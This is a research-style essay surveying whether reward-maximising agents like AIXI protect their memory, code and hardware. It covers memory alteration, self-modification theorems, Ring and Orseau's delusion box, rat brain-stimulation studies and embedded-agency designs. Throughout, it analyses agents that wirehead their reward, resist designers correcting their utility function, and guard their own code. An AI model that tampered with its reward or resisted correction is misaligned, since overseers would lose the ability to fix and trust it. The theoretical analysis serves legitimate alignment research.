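The agent can still have an indirect reason to care about the button. If its engineers give it less reward whenever they see the button down, regardless of what else it does, the agent will learn to keep the button up.

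### Memory

The author concludes that AIXI will never act to prevent its memory from being erased. The agent can't learn from experience that erasure is bad, because each erasure also removes the experience.

Even an agent that knew about the erasure beforehand would have this problem if it planned as AIXI does. For example, a robot might have learned which of ten levers gives a reward of 1 per step, while the other nine give nothing. If someone erases its memory, it has to find the lever again, and on average it will pull 4.5 wrong ones first. At a discount factor of 0.99, it loses about 4.4 in discounted reward. But the robot calculates its future actions as though it would still have its whole history, so it expects to go straight to the right lever and would accept the erasure for a reward of 0.1.

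An agent may learn to avoid erasure for some other reason, for example if attempts to erase its memory sometimes fail and leave it with false memories.

False memories are different because the agent can sometimes detect them. Suppose it remembers having 3 Grues, then 3 again, then 5, and knows of no way to make two at once. It takes its memories to be accurate, so it concludes that something odd happened in the world. It will then try to make such events happen more often if this one seems to have been good, or prevent them if it seems to have been bad.

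But the agent has difficulty finding the cause. If someone presses a button at step 100 and this alters the memory of step 90, the odd event appears to come ten steps before the press. The author suggests that an agent skilled at predicting people could solve this. It might notice that odd events happen when people are in a certain mood, and that they press the button ten steps later. It would then try to keep them out of that mood.

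A critic in the discussion replied that a perfect alteration leaves nothing to detect, because the agent will believe the past was always that way. He added that AIXI can't model a change that reaches backwards in time unless it adopts a model in which the whole history is fixed in advance. In that case, he said, it has no reason to prefer one action to another. The author answered that he meant imperfect alterations, and that people's plans to press the button might come before the odd event. Another reader asked whether AIXI could protect itself if it couldn't see any people. It probably couldn't, since it would have nothing to connect the odd events with.

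So AIXI protects its memory from alteration only when the alteration is clumsy, the apparent effect is bad and the agent can see some sign of the cause. Even then, it isn't trying to keep its memory accurate. Engineers could repeatedly insert into a robot's memory a false record of receiving a reward of 5 just after someone entered the room. The robot would come to expect a reward of 5 from each visitor and would try to attract more visitors. It would then be helping to falsify its own memory and would get no reward for doing so.

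### Parts that a trainer can make valuable

A trainer can give AIXI a reason to protect a part that it would otherwise neglect. *Can AIXI be trained to do anything a human can?*, a follow-up by the same author, returns to AIXI's actual design and puts a person in charge of its reward, as Hutter suggested. The trainer might punish AIXI when danger approaches, and might also reward AIXI for leaving a repair robot intact, improving it or building copies of it. AIXI might then act as though it valued being repaired. The author concludes that AIXI could behave as if it had a sense of self-preservation, although it could never develop one.

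A trainer could equally reward AIXI for damaging its own hardware. The follow-up suggests rewarding it for pressing a button that cuts short its own calculations, which would help it in games where thinking less is an advantage. AIXI's behaviour towards its processor would then depend entirely on what the trainer rewarded.

One reader pointed out that if an agent had learned only to predict the trainer, it would have reason to remove the trainer's fear instead of the danger. The author called this a very valid point.

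Another reader argued that training only changes the agent's starting assumptions. If s₀ is the record of the training and P is the agent's original probability distribution, the trained agent gives any later history s the probability

$$P'(s) = P(s_0 s \mid s_0)$$

A designer who knows which distribution to aim for could build it in directly, which is a fair criticism of training as a general solution. But a designer may find it easier to punish a robot for touching its memory than to write down the distribution with the same effect.

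### Agents that predict changes to themselves

AIXI neglects its decision algorithm because it calculates as if the way it chooses could never change. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies agents for which such changes are possible. At each step, the agent chooses both an action in the world and the policy it will follow at the next step. In another version of the model, it chooses its next utility function instead of its next policy, and the utility function determines the policy. An agent that acts differently as it gains experience does not modify itself in this sense, because a single policy specifies what to do after every possible history. An example of self-modification is a Mars rover running into a rock and damaging its computer.

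Everitt and colleagues distinguish three ways an agent can calculate value. An *ignorant* agent assumes its current policy will choose all its later actions. A *realistic* agent predicts its later actions from the policy it will have by then, but judges the results by its current utility function. A *hedonistic* agent judges each later step by the utility function it will have at that step.

In their example, a chess-playing agent receives reward for legal moves and for winning. It finds a bug in its text interface that lets it replace its utility function with one that assigns 1 to every situation. Suppose it earns 0.5 per step by playing well, but would earn only 0.1 per step if it had no incentive to play well. At a discount factor of 0.99, it would calculate the following values.

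| Type of agent | Value of keeping its utility function | Value of replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | 50 | 50 |
| Realistic | 50 | 10 |
| Hedonistic | 50 | 100 |

Everitt and colleagues prove that the ignorant agent assigns the same value to two plans that differ only in a self-modification (Theorem 15). It is therefore indifferent to such changes and may damage its own circuits by accident. AIXI and the robot that sheds its memory board both calculate value this way.

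The hedonistic agent has a reason to change its goal, because the new utility function gives it the highest possible value (Theorem 14). After the change, it might care only about surviving to enjoy its new utility, or it might not mind being shut down. Everitt and colleagues leave open the exact conditions for each outcome.

Only the realistic agent protects its policy and its goal. It may still rewrite itself, but any policy it adopts will act as well as the original one, judged by the original utility function (Theorem 16). The proof relies on the agent giving every possible percept a nonzero probability. If a new policy would choose badly after some percept, adopting it has lower value, so an agent that chooses optimally won't adopt it. The guarantee covers only the course of events that the agent's actions lead to, so a new policy could contain bad instructions for situations the agent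 never reaches.

Omohundro argued that capable systems would preserve their goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the system's future self still pursues it. Theorem 16 of Everitt and colleagues supports him if the agent predicts what changing itself would do and judges the result by its present utility function. They also assume that the agent already knows the effect of every available modification, and they don't consider changes that people might make to it.

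A realistic agent may protect more of itself than its designers want. It will resist their attempts to correct a badly chosen utility function. If exploring lowers its expected utility, it may rewrite itself to stop exploring.

For a reward-maximiser, the utility of a step is the latest reward. If the agent is realistic, it has reason to remain a reward-maximiser and to protect the circuits that make it good at maximising reward. It has no such reason to keep the reward dependent on winning at chess. Everitt and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't rule out the agent altering the chessboard program so that it gives a high reward without a win.

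### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau use a *delusion box* to model this kind of tampering. The box sits between the world and the agent's inputs, and at each step the agent can send it a short program that changes what comes through. At first the box passes everything on unchanged. A reward-maximiser that discovers the box can program it to replace every reward with 1, the maximum.

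The agent may not be certain that the box exists. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box, and r the average reward it expects without using it. If it tries to use the box, it expects at least P per step, even if it would get nothing when there is no box. If it doesn't try, it expects at most r when there is a box and at most 1 when there isn't. Using the box is therefore certain to be better when

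$$P > P\,r + (1 - P), \quad\text{that is, when}\quad P > \frac{1}{2 - r}$$

When r is 0.5, the agent will use the box once P is above about 0.67. When r is 0.9, the threshold rises to about 0.91, because an agent that already does well has less to gain.

Ring and Orseau say only that the agent will start using the box at or before these conservative thresholds, and it might start much sooner. Suppose the agent would earn 0.5 per step without trying to use a box, whether or not there is one, and a failed attempt loses it only one step's reward. At a discount factor of 0.99, trying is worth 100P + 49.5(1 − P), compared with 50 for not trying. The agent should therefore try once P is above about 1 per cent.

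An agent with the box no longer needs whatever would otherwise generate its reward, such as a trainer with a button. It still has reason to protect the box itself, the wiring and the register, because it needs them to deliver a high number, whether or not that number is accurate.

People who discuss AIXI online disagree about what it would do after seizing control of its reward. Some think it would just keep pressing its own button, since every plan that includes pressing it gives the same maximum reward. Others think it would take steps to make itself safe. The plans are equally good only if they are equally likely to keep the reward coming. At a discount factor of 0.99, a 1 per cent risk before each later step that someone will permanently disconnect the button halves the agent's expected discounted reward, as does the same risk of destruction. The agent would therefore give up a lot of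 reward to remove the risk of disconnection, provided its model includes that risk.

The delusion box lets an agent alter its own observations. A reward-maximiser can keep watching for threats while using the box, because it has to falsify only its reward. Ring and Orseau contrast it with an agent that seeks to predict its observations correctly. That agent has to replace its observations with something predictable, so it can't see danger coming. An agent that seeks knowledge has no lasting use for the box, because it can't learn anything about the world from it.

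### When a reward-maximiser acts only to preserve its code

Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and write the agent's code. An infinitely fast computer outside the environment runs whatever code it finds there. They compare the reward-maximiser with a *survival agent*, which has a utility of 1 at each step when its code is still the original and 0 when it isn't. They argue that the best behaviour for the two agents is exactly the same (Statement 6), under these conditions:

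- The agent knows the true environment and has a working delusion box.
- Both agents look equally far ahead.
- The agent's code can only be the original or a "simpleton" that always takes the same action.
- The simpleton sets the box to deliver a reward of 0 and makes no attempt to restore the original code.
- The agent can still receive all the real information from the world, including the real reward, while the box falsifies the reward that counts.

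While its original code is intact, the agent sets the box to deliver a reward of 1. If the simpleton has replaced that code, the reward is 0. The agent therefore maximises its reward exactly when it preserves its code.

This result depends on the box. Without it, an agent that earns 0.5 per step values its future at 50. It would accept a 40 per cent chance of becoming a simpleton in return for a 60 per cent chance of earning 1 per step, because that gamble is worth 60. A survival agent would refuse. An agent with the box already earns 1 per step, so it has nothing to gain from a gamble.

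The restriction to two programs is just as important. Suppose the code could also become a third program, which keeps the box set to 1 and guards it as well as the original does, but can no longer play chess. The survival agent would resist this change, but the reward-maximiser would be indifferent, because it has reason to protect only the features of its code that maintain its reward.

Statement 6 also assumes that the agent already knows that altered code means zero reward. The agent uses the true environment as its model and predicts each later action from the code that will be in place by then, so it is a realistic agent in the sense of Everitt and colleagues. An agent that planned as AIXI does would assume that it would still set the box to 1 after someone had overwritten its code. It would predict a value of 100 whether or not the code was overwritten, so it would have no reason to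 protect the code. A realistic agent that saw only a 1 per cent chance of losing its reward if its code was overwritten would expect to lose 1 out of 100, so it would let someone overwrite the code for a reward of 2.

Ring and Orseau think it reasonable to assume that a learning agent would come to behave like the agent that knows the environment. They don't prove this, and they describe most of their results as statements with supporting arguments. An agent can't learn from a permanent change to its code, just as it can't learn from its own destruction, but it might learn from temporary changes. They describe an environment that deletes the agent's code for one step, then restores it, whenever the agent takes a certain action. A realistic agent could learn from such episodes that losing its code reduces its reward.

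An earlier paper, *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011), introduced the Simpleton Gambit, a problem about whether an agent would choose to modify itself to its own detriment. In that paper, the environment could read the agent's code but not write it. Statement 6 adds the danger that something other than the agent will change the code.

### Rats that chose stimulation over food

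Animals can also neglect their bodies when they have direct access to reward. Rats will press a lever to receive electrical stimulation in certain parts of the brain. Routtenberg and Lindy (1965), in *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, studied how access to this stimulation affected hungry rats' lever-pressing for food. Shizgal, in *On the neural computation of utility*, cites their experiment as evidence that rats will work for stimulation even when it means missing their only chance to eat that day.

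Rossi and Stutz (1978), in *The self-deprivation phenomenon*, tested 16 rats, first with water and then with food. Each rat went without water for 23½ hours a day, then had half an hour in which it could press a lever for water. Once its rate of pressing was steady, the experimenters switched on a second lever on the opposite wall, which gave 0.3 seconds of brain stimulation per press. For four days, the rat could use either lever. After two weeks with free access to food and water, the rats repeated the procedure with food pellets.

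Rossi and Stutz classed a rat as depriving itself if it pressed for water or food at less than half its earlier rate on all four days, without any recovery. Eight of the 16 rats deprived themselves of both water and food. On average, these eight ignored both almost completely. The other eight kept eating and drinking.

The experimenters tested whether the stimulation made the rats less hungry or thirsty. They recorded when each rat had stimulated itself and later delivered stimulation in the same pattern while only the water or food lever worked. This did not significantly reduce lever-pressing for food or water. The rats still wanted both, but eight of them preferred stimulation when they had to choose.

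Those eight rats had also pressed faster for stimulation before the choice began, which fits the view that the stimulation was more rewarding for them. Seven of them had electrodes in the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of nerve fibres associated with reward, and none of the other rats did. Rossi and Stutz therefore couldn't separate the effect of the reward's strength from the effect of the electrode's location.

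*Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation* reports a later experiment in which rats received continuous stimulation of the same bundle for up to six weeks. They lost weight at first, but their weight stabilised within one to three weeks and then rose. The paper presents this as refuting the idea that such stimulation outweighs the need to eat, but the rats received stimulation whatever they did, so they never had to give it up to eat. Their recovery is consistent with Rossi and Stutz's finding that stimulation given this way leaves eating largely intact.

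Shizgal suggests why the stimulation can compete so well with food. The value of food and drink normally depends on what the body needs. When he and his colleagues depleted rats of sodium, salt solution became much more valuable to them, but the value of the stimulation didn't change. He infers that the electrode acts at a point in the brain after the body's needs have affected the value of food and drink. The delusion box similarly supplies a reward that no longer depends on what it was supposed to measure.

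The rats behaved like an agent using a delusion box, not like the survival agent. An agent that knew starvation would end its stimulation could have a strong reason to eat. Suppose it receives a reward of 1 for each step of stimulation and has one last chance to eat. Eating would interrupt the stimulation for 30 steps, but the agent could then continue it forever without starving. At a discount factor of 0.99, eating is worth about 74. If the agent would otherwise starve after 100 steps, not eating is worth about 63, so it should eat. If it would starve after 200 steps, not eating is worth about 87, so it should not eat. The experiments don't establish whether the rats failed to predict the harm or gave it too little weight.

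### What reward gives the agent reason to protect

In this table, an "AIXI-like" agent assumes that damage can't change how it will choose, while a "realistic" agent predicts its later choices from the code and memory it will have by then. Both are assumed to expect positive future reward.

| Part | Does reward give a reason to protect it? | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Power supply | Yes | The model predicts that losing power will end or lower later reward; a pause alone costs nothing |
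| Limbs and sensors | Yes | They contribute to later reward |
| Source of reward, such as a trainer | Sometimes | The agent can't supply its own reward more reliably |
| Wiring and reward register | Yes | The model predicts that damage will lower reward; accuracy doesn't matter |
| Delusion box | Yes | It gives more reward than the agent could otherwise earn |
| Decision algorithm | AIXI-like: no. Realistic: yes | The realistic agent predicts that the change will lead to less rewarding actions |
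| Goal of maximising reward | AIXI-like: no. Realistic: yes | The realistic agent judges the change by its present goal |
| Memory, against erasure | AIXI-like: no. Realistic: yes | The realistic agent predicts that it will need the memory to earn reward |
| Memory, against alteration | AIXI-like: sometimes. Realistic: yes | The AIXI-like agent detects a change for the worse and can predict when it will happen; the realistic agent predicts that false memories will lead to less rewarding actions |

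## Agents that can model damage to their own decision-making

AIXI misjudges the memory board because its history records each wrong pull as its own choice, which no program has to explain.

*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) gives another example of this mistake and credits the example to Samuel Alexander. A robot cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms can flip bits in its memory and make it misbehave. Suppose the robot earns 1 per step in the corridor. In a radioactive room it earns 1.5 for each correct action, but half its actions there go wrong and earn nothing. At a discount factor of 0.99, working in the room is worth 75 and working in the corridor is worth 100. AIXI would value the room at 150 and go back in after every failure, because it plans its later actions instead of predicting them.

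Several researchers have tried to design agents that avoid this mistake. Some designs change what the agent remembers about its own actions, and others change what it predicts or how it plans.

### Recalculating past choices

The definition of AIXI fixes its behaviour only after histories that it could have produced itself, so one has to extend the definition to say what AIXI does after someone has interfered with its actions. In the simplest extension, AIXI takes the history as it stands and picks the best action from there. Wyeth compares this to taking over a video game controller from a friend who has been playing badly. The friend's mistakes give the new player no reason to expect the controller to fail.

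Wyeth and Hutter devised a different extension, which Wyeth now calls *hardened AIXI*. It ignores the actions that the robot really took and works out the ones that AIXI would have chosen:

1. The agent calculates what it would do at the first step, with no history.
2. It takes the first percept from memory and calculates what it would do at the second step, given that percept and its calculated first action.
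3. It continues in this way up to the present.
4. It treats the calculated actions and the real percepts as its history, and picks its next action.

The agent can still see what the robot really did if its percepts include a picture of it, for example from a camera pointed at the arm. Here is part of a possible record from the robot with two levers:

| Step | Memory board | Calculated choice | Lever the arm pulls | Reward |
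|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | In | Left | Left | 1 |
| 2 | In | Right | Right | 1 |
| 3 | Out | Right | Left | 0 |
| 4 | Out | Left | Left | 1.01 |
| 5 | In | Right | Right | 1 |

At step 3, ordinary AIXI would record that it chose the left lever, which was the wrong one. Hardened AIXI records that it chose the right lever and that the arm pulled the left one. Its programs take the calculated choices as inputs, so they must also account for the arm doing something else. After enough such steps, the shortest explanation is that the arm is unreliable when the board is out. The agent then values removing the board at 50.5 instead of 101, so it leaves the board in.

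The agent has learned only that the arm stops following its choices when the board is missing. That is enough for it to protect the board, even though it still has no hypothesis in which the board computes those choices. To learn this about the arm, it needs an intact record of its percepts and a processor that is working properly again when it recalculates.

Such an agent should come to treat its choices as effective only when its processor is working, rather than conclude that they never affect anything. The second conclusion might seem to follow because a closed program could predict the arm's movements from the physics of the processor alone. Wyeth replies that the processor's output is very hard to predict from physics, whereas the agent calculates its own choice exactly. Suppose a closed program gives each actual movement of the arm a probability of 0.9, and a program that takes the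 choice as an input gives it a probability of 1. After 100 steps with a working processor, the second program leads by about 15 bits of log-probability. It loses this advantage when the processor is faulty.

### What the theorem proves

Wyeth's theorem makes part of this precise. It uses the real environment, μ, and a rule, *f*, that gives the probability of each intended action turning into some other action. The rule can depend on the history, so it can describe damage that begins when an anvil lands. A second environment, μ_f, includes this corruption. It accepts the intended action, alters it according to *f*, and passes the result to μ.

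Wyeth proves that hardened AIXI, with its actions corrupted by *f*, receives any given sequence of percepts in μ with the same probability as ordinary AIXI does in μ_f, where nothing interferes with its choices. Percepts include rewards, so the two agents have the same value:

$$V_{\mu}^{\,f \circ \text{hardened AIXI}} = V_{\mu_f}^{\,\text{AIXI}}$$

The proof relies on hardened AIXI choosing its actions from its percepts alone. If it breaks ties in a fixed way, each sequence of percepts determines a single sequence of intended actions. The probability of the percepts is then a sum over every way *f* could have altered those actions, weighted by the probability that μ would respond with those percepts. This sum is the definition of μ_f.

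A faulty processor thus becomes the same kind of problem as a faulty motor, which AIXI can learn about in the ordinary way. If someone pressed the button that reverses the agent's outputs, ordinary AIXI would get a reward of 0 at every step from then on. Hardened AIXI can learn that its outputs now have the opposite effect and swap them, after which it loses nothing. Like ordinary AIXI, it has little reason to guard the button, but in its case because the button does little harm.

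The theorem shows that two values are equal, but both could be low. If ordinary AIXI would destroy itself in μ_f because it had not yet learned to avoid anvils, hardened AIXI would destroy itself in μ with the same probability. Wyeth interprets the result as showing that hardened AIXI deals optimally with any corruption that a program could describe. "Optimally" here means as well as AIXI would given its prior beliefs, which may be wrong about a danger it has never encountered.

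### From harmless tampering to the anvil

Wyeth argues separately and informally that hardened AIXI would avoid the anvil. In the scenario, before engineers give the robot powerful actuators, they show it data about the world and tamper with its processor in ways that do no lasting harm. Because the effects of the tampering follow the laws of physics, the agent gives more weight to programs in which the physics of the processor determines when its actions go wrong. Those programs also suggest that dropping an anvil on the processor would corrupt the agent's actions permanently, perhaps leaving it with a reward of 0 forever, so it would strongly prefer not to drop one.

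If this is right, it extends Cyan's argument about the laws of physics to the processor. That argument was weak for ordinary AIXI because a splice program needs no extra code to predict that actions will continue after the processor is gone. But a splice program that always inserts the agent's choice unchanged gets the hardened agent's history wrong whenever the board was out. A corrected program has to link the processor's state to the arm's movements. It would then need extra code for an exception to predict that crushing the processor does no harm.

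The agent also has to infer that the damage would be permanent, although engineers have reversed every corruption it has experienced. Bensinger's objection to teaching an agent with temporary punishments applies here. If the agent has learned that its actions go wrong while the board is missing, it should expect lasting trouble from an anvil, because a crushed board stays missing. But it might instead have learned that its actions go wrong for ten steps after someone opens the case, and it might expect the same of the anvil. At a reward of 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, ten steps' reward is worth about 9.6, so it would then drop the anvil for a reward of 10. Engineers could make the agent more likely to learn the first rule by leaving the board out for varying lengths of time.

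Wyeth acknowledges that his argument assumes someone has physically built a very good approximation of AIXI. He adds that a cruder approximation that later gained computing power might recalculate its earlier choices, find that they differ from what it actually did, and classify its past mistakes as corruption. It might then seek still more computing power to reduce the supposed corruption. Wyeth was unable to prove that this would happen.

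He also notes that the agent can learn about its own processor only through interference that affects its performance. It may be unable to work out that it is a computer just by observing that computers exist, though he is unsure whether this is true and can't think of a case in which it would matter.

A reader added that damage may be easier to predict than improvement. An agent could form a rough idea of how it would act with half its memory, but it could not predict what a version of itself ten times as clever would do. Wyeth agreed that improvements might be harder to understand. In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, he goes further and says he no longer believes that AIXI theory can directly deal with agents with limited computing power.

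### Predicting actions and percepts together

A more obvious repair is to have the agent predict its own actions the same way it predicts everything else. Wyeth and Hutter study such an agent, *joint AIXI*, in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Its hypotheses are programs that generate the whole history, including the actions, whereas AIXI's programs take the actions as inputs. Joint AIXI therefore also treats its own actions as evidence about which program is right.

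This causes a problem because, as with AIXI, the agent's choices are harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so no hypothesis generates the agent's actual actions. Wyeth and Hutter have no guarantee about what those actions will look like, so they consider the worst case, in which an adversary picks them.

Joint AIXI's model can fail in what may be the simplest environment possible. At each step the agent outputs 0 or 1, and its reward is the number it has just output. AIXI's model includes a short program that copies the action into the reward, and this program is never wrong. If the program is 10 bits long, AIXI's model gives the true sequence of rewards a probability of about one in a thousand or more, however long the sequence becomes. But for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's model gives the true rewards a probability that falls towards zero (Theorem 7), so it keeps making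 errors about a rule that a person would spot at once.

Normalising the model partly fixes this. If the environment is deterministic and the percepts never stop, the normalised model's probability for the correct next percept approaches 1, whatever actions the adversary picks (Theorem 11). Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this result extends to environments that involve chance, but they leave the question open.

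Neither theorem settles how joint AIXI would behave if someone built it. Its own policy would choose the actions, and that policy might never produce a sequence that causes the failure. In the copying environment, for example, the best policy is to output 1 every time. Even the model without normalisation would learn to predict the resulting endless run of 1s, because a program can generate it. The convergence result covers only the actions that an agent actually takes, so it doesn't establish what an agent that has never dropped an anvil expects to happen if it drops one.

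Normalisation also has a drawback for an agent that ought to anticipate its own destruction. It removes the missing probability, so the agent could still represent destruction as a reward of 0 forever, but not as an end to its observations and rewards.

Like AIXI, Joint AIXI plans on the assumption that it will choose well at every later step. It therefore assigns a value of 101 to removing the memory board, even if its model predicts that it will make wrong pulls afterwards. An agent can predict its own malfunction perfectly and still ignore that prediction when planning.

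### Planning with the actions the agent expects to take

*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya et al., 2023) defines an agent called Self-AIXI that uses predictions of its own actions. It keeps one set of hypotheses about the environment and another about its own policy. It estimates the value of each possible action by assuming that its later actions will follow the policy it predicts, and then picks the action with the highest value. It therefore maximises over only its next action, whereas AIXI maximises over every step of the plan.

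In the radioactive room, Self-AIXI could learn from its own record that half its actions go wrong. It would then value the room at 75 and stay in the corridor. It is close to what Everitt and colleagues call a realistic agent, because it judges a plan by what it will actually do.

Catt and colleagues designed Self-AIXI for a different purpose. AIXI plans from scratch at each step and then discards the results, and they wanted an agent that could store those results in a prediction of its own behaviour. They prove that Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's under an assumption they call *sensible off-policy*. In their experiments, an approximation of Self-AIXI outperformed an approximation of AIXI in three environments and matched it in two.

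The theorem is not evidence about self-preservation, because in its setting the agent's own calculation always produces its actions and nothing can damage the processor. Approaching AIXI's performance is a good result in that setting, but in a world with a removable memory board, an agent that approached AIXI's behaviour would remove the board.

Self-AIXI also learns about itself only from its own actions, and about the environment only from its percepts. Seeing an anvil disable an identical robot would change Self-AIXI's beliefs about anvils and robots, but would not directly change the weights it gives to hypotheses about its own policy.

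An agent that predicts its own actions can also be too cautious. Wyeth gives the example of "sink or swim", suggested by a commenter known as Diffractor. The agent wants to reach another island and is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose staying put is worth 50, reaching the other island is worth 100 and drowning is worth 0. AIXI assumes that it will swim, so it values jumping in at 100. An agent that gives itself only a 40 per cent chance of choosing to swim values jumping in at 40, so it stays put. If it had jumped, it would have swum, because swimming is the better action once it is in the water, but it can't discover this without jumping.

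Designers could remove the agent's doubts by having it plan as AIXI does, but it would then stop accounting for damage to its processor. Wyeth suspects that some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable.

### Reflective oracles

Self-AIXI's theorem requires the agent's actual policy to be among its hypotheses, and Catt and colleagues leave open which set of policies would satisfy this. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had already avoided the same problem for AIXI by using a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about the probable output of programs, including programs that consult the oracle. To avoid paradoxes, it may answer at random in borderline cases.

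If the agent and its hypotheses can all consult the oracle, the agent is no harder to compute than the environments it considers. Its hypotheses can then include an environment that contains another copy of the agent. Wyeth and Hutter regard this *reflective AIXI* as an excellent approach, partly because a program can approximate at least one reflective oracle ever more closely. They think its most serious limitation is that it still assumes unlimited computing power.

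Reflective AIXI can represent a copy of itself elsewhere in its environment, which helps it predict rivals and partners. This does not by itself mean that it expects its own choices to get worse if its processor is damaged.

In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth combines the oracle with joint prediction and one-step planning. The resulting agent, *self-reflective AIXI*, handles corrupted actions without recalculating its past choices. If its predictions are correct and interference only sometimes changes its action, the agent takes the best available action, allowing for the interference. Wyeth distinguishes this from situations in which the agent's choice makes no difference, so all choices are equally good.

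Wyeth assumes that interference always leaves each possible action at least some fixed chance of occurring, which guarantees that the agent keeps getting evidence about all of them. He uses this assumption to show that the agent would learn to value its actions correctly. The assumption is awkward for a theory of self-preservation, because an agent that may take any action at any step will eventually drop the anvil. Wyeth acknowledges that the assumption makes the agent explore without a separate mechanism for exploration, and he calls his examples contrived.

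Wyeth also offered a theorem about self-trust, which said that in a deterministic environment, an agent nearly certain that it would keep choosing well, one step at a time, would perform almost as well as the best possible policy. He later added a note saying that the proof fails because the agent may underestimate the value of actions it doesn't take, and that he doubts the theorem is true as stated. No title on his list of posts up to mid-August 2026 mentions a corrected proof.

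### Hypotheses about a universe that includes the agent

The most extensive work in this direction is *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, which researchers at Google and elsewhere, including Hutter, published in November 2025. Its agents consider hypotheses about whole universes, each of which describes both the environment and the agent. The paper uses reflective oracles, among other methods, to construct agents whose hypotheses include the universe they are in. Their predictions then converge to the truth, even if the future differs from the past.

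Unlike Self-AIXI, such an agent can treat facts about the world as evidence about itself, and vice versa. Its preference for simple hypotheses makes it more likely to do so. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to describe one robot's decision-making. Describing two unrelated robots in the same universe takes about 2,000 bits, but describing two identical ones takes only a little over 1,000, because the description can use the same program twice. The agent therefore starts out strongly inclined to believe that a similar-looking robot makes decisions the same way it does.

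The paper applies this mainly to cooperation. When two identical agents must each choose whether to cooperate with the other or betray it, both can cooperate because each treats its own choice as evidence of what the other will do.

The same reasoning would help with the anvil problem, though the paper is mainly about how agents behave towards one another. If an anvil falls on one of two identical robots and that robot stops acting, the survivor has evidence about its own processor. This improves on the earlier thought experiment with copies of AIXItl in a room, where the survivors could learn about their bodies and reward pathways but not about their choices. The agent benefits only if it plans using the actions it predicts, as Self-AIXI does.

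Convergence to the truth doesn't help an agent that drops an anvil on itself before it has learned enough.

### When the environment computes the agent

All these agents start from AIXI and weaken its boundary. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, remove the boundary altogether. They first place the agent's code and memory in the environment, where other things can alter them, while an outside machine still runs the code. They then remove the outside machine as well, so that the environment computes the agent as it computes everything else. They define the value of a history as

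$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

Here π_t is the agent's state at step t, ρ is the probability that the environment produces that state, γ_t is the weight given to step t, and u is a utility function. The formula contains no separate actions and no maximisation over later choices. The only choice is the initial program, and the best program is the one with the highest value within the length limit.

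Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to fixed local rules. The agent begins as a square of cells that contains a pattern they call its heart. The utility is 1 at each step while the heart is intact and 0 otherwise. Moving patterns from outside can destroy the heart, so the best initial program keeps it intact for the longest expected time. That program may need to learn about its surroundings and react in sophisticated ways.

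This agent protects itself because its designers defined its utility as the survival of its heart. Orseau and Ring also suggest a utility that counts the live cells in the whole grid, and an agent built to maximise that count would let its heart be destroyed if this led to more live cells. The agent's program need not contain the utility function or any description of itself, so if a thick wall of cells kept the heart safe for longest, the best program would be that wall.

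The framework covers every kind of damage, since any part of the agent can change. But it gives designers almost no help in finding the best program. Orseau and Ring admit that they "greatly lack insight" into ρ, which represents the universe we live in. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* points out that the framework has no method for calculating ρ, because the framework makes no assumptions about what the agent observes. For a similar reason, Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the framework is a useful theory of intelligence.

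Agents that reason about their future selves as ordinary objects can also face logical problems. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) summarises work by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on a self-modifying agent that reasons in formal logic. In their model, a naively designed agent can put off an important task forever. For example, a robot that needs a shelter could decide at every step that its next version will build it, so the shelter never gets built.

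An agent cannot model itself completely. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) proves that the capacity of an agent simulated by its environment cannot exceed the size of its internal state, which is finite. A rough self-model may still be enough for such an agent to predict that a falling anvil would damage it.

### An accurate self-model and a reason to survive

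Even if an agent has learned exactly what an anvil would do to its processor, whether it protects the processor depends on how it values the result. An agent that expects only negative rewards prefers destruction. If every step brings a reward of −1, ordinary AIXI, using a splice program, expects the blow to change nothing and so has no reason to drop the anvil. A hardened AIXI that has learned the truth drops the anvil because, with its better self-model, it expects the blow to end the penalties.

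The same is true of agents that pursue something other than reward. Ring and Orseau describe a goal-seeking agent that receives a utility of 1 when it reaches its goal, which it can do only once. Each step of delay halves the value of reaching it. Suppose one route reaches the goal at the next step and destroys the agent immediately afterwards, while a safe route takes one step longer. The fatal route is worth twice as much, so the agent takes it, even if it knows it will be destroyed. After reaching the goal, it has no more utility to gain and so no reason to protect itself.

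Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent has a more lasting reason to keep its code intact, because it must choose intelligently to keep learning. But staying intact doesn't itself bring new knowledge, and they conclude that this agent cannot be equivalent to one that seeks only to survive. If the radioactive room were the only place left with anything to learn, the agent could have good reason to go in.

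## Agents trained by reward that do not plan for reward

Almost all the agents described so far choose an action by calculating how much reward it will bring. Many systems trained with reinforcement learning don't work this way. A training program calculates the reward and uses it to adjust a neural network, and the finished network may never receive a reward again. Such a network may not satisfy the first premise of the future-reward argument, that the agent takes the action with the highest expected future reward according to its model. It may still avoid damage, but the argument would not explain why.

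### Turner's argument and a reply

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses reward over finishing the task when it can have only one. He argues that training by reward will not generally produce such agents.

In one of Turner's examples, a human trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as those that recognise rubbish and move the arm towards it. Turner doubts that the robot would seize the button after learning what it does, because training has strengthened computations about rubbish, not the button, and pressing the button would only make the robot more likely to press it again.

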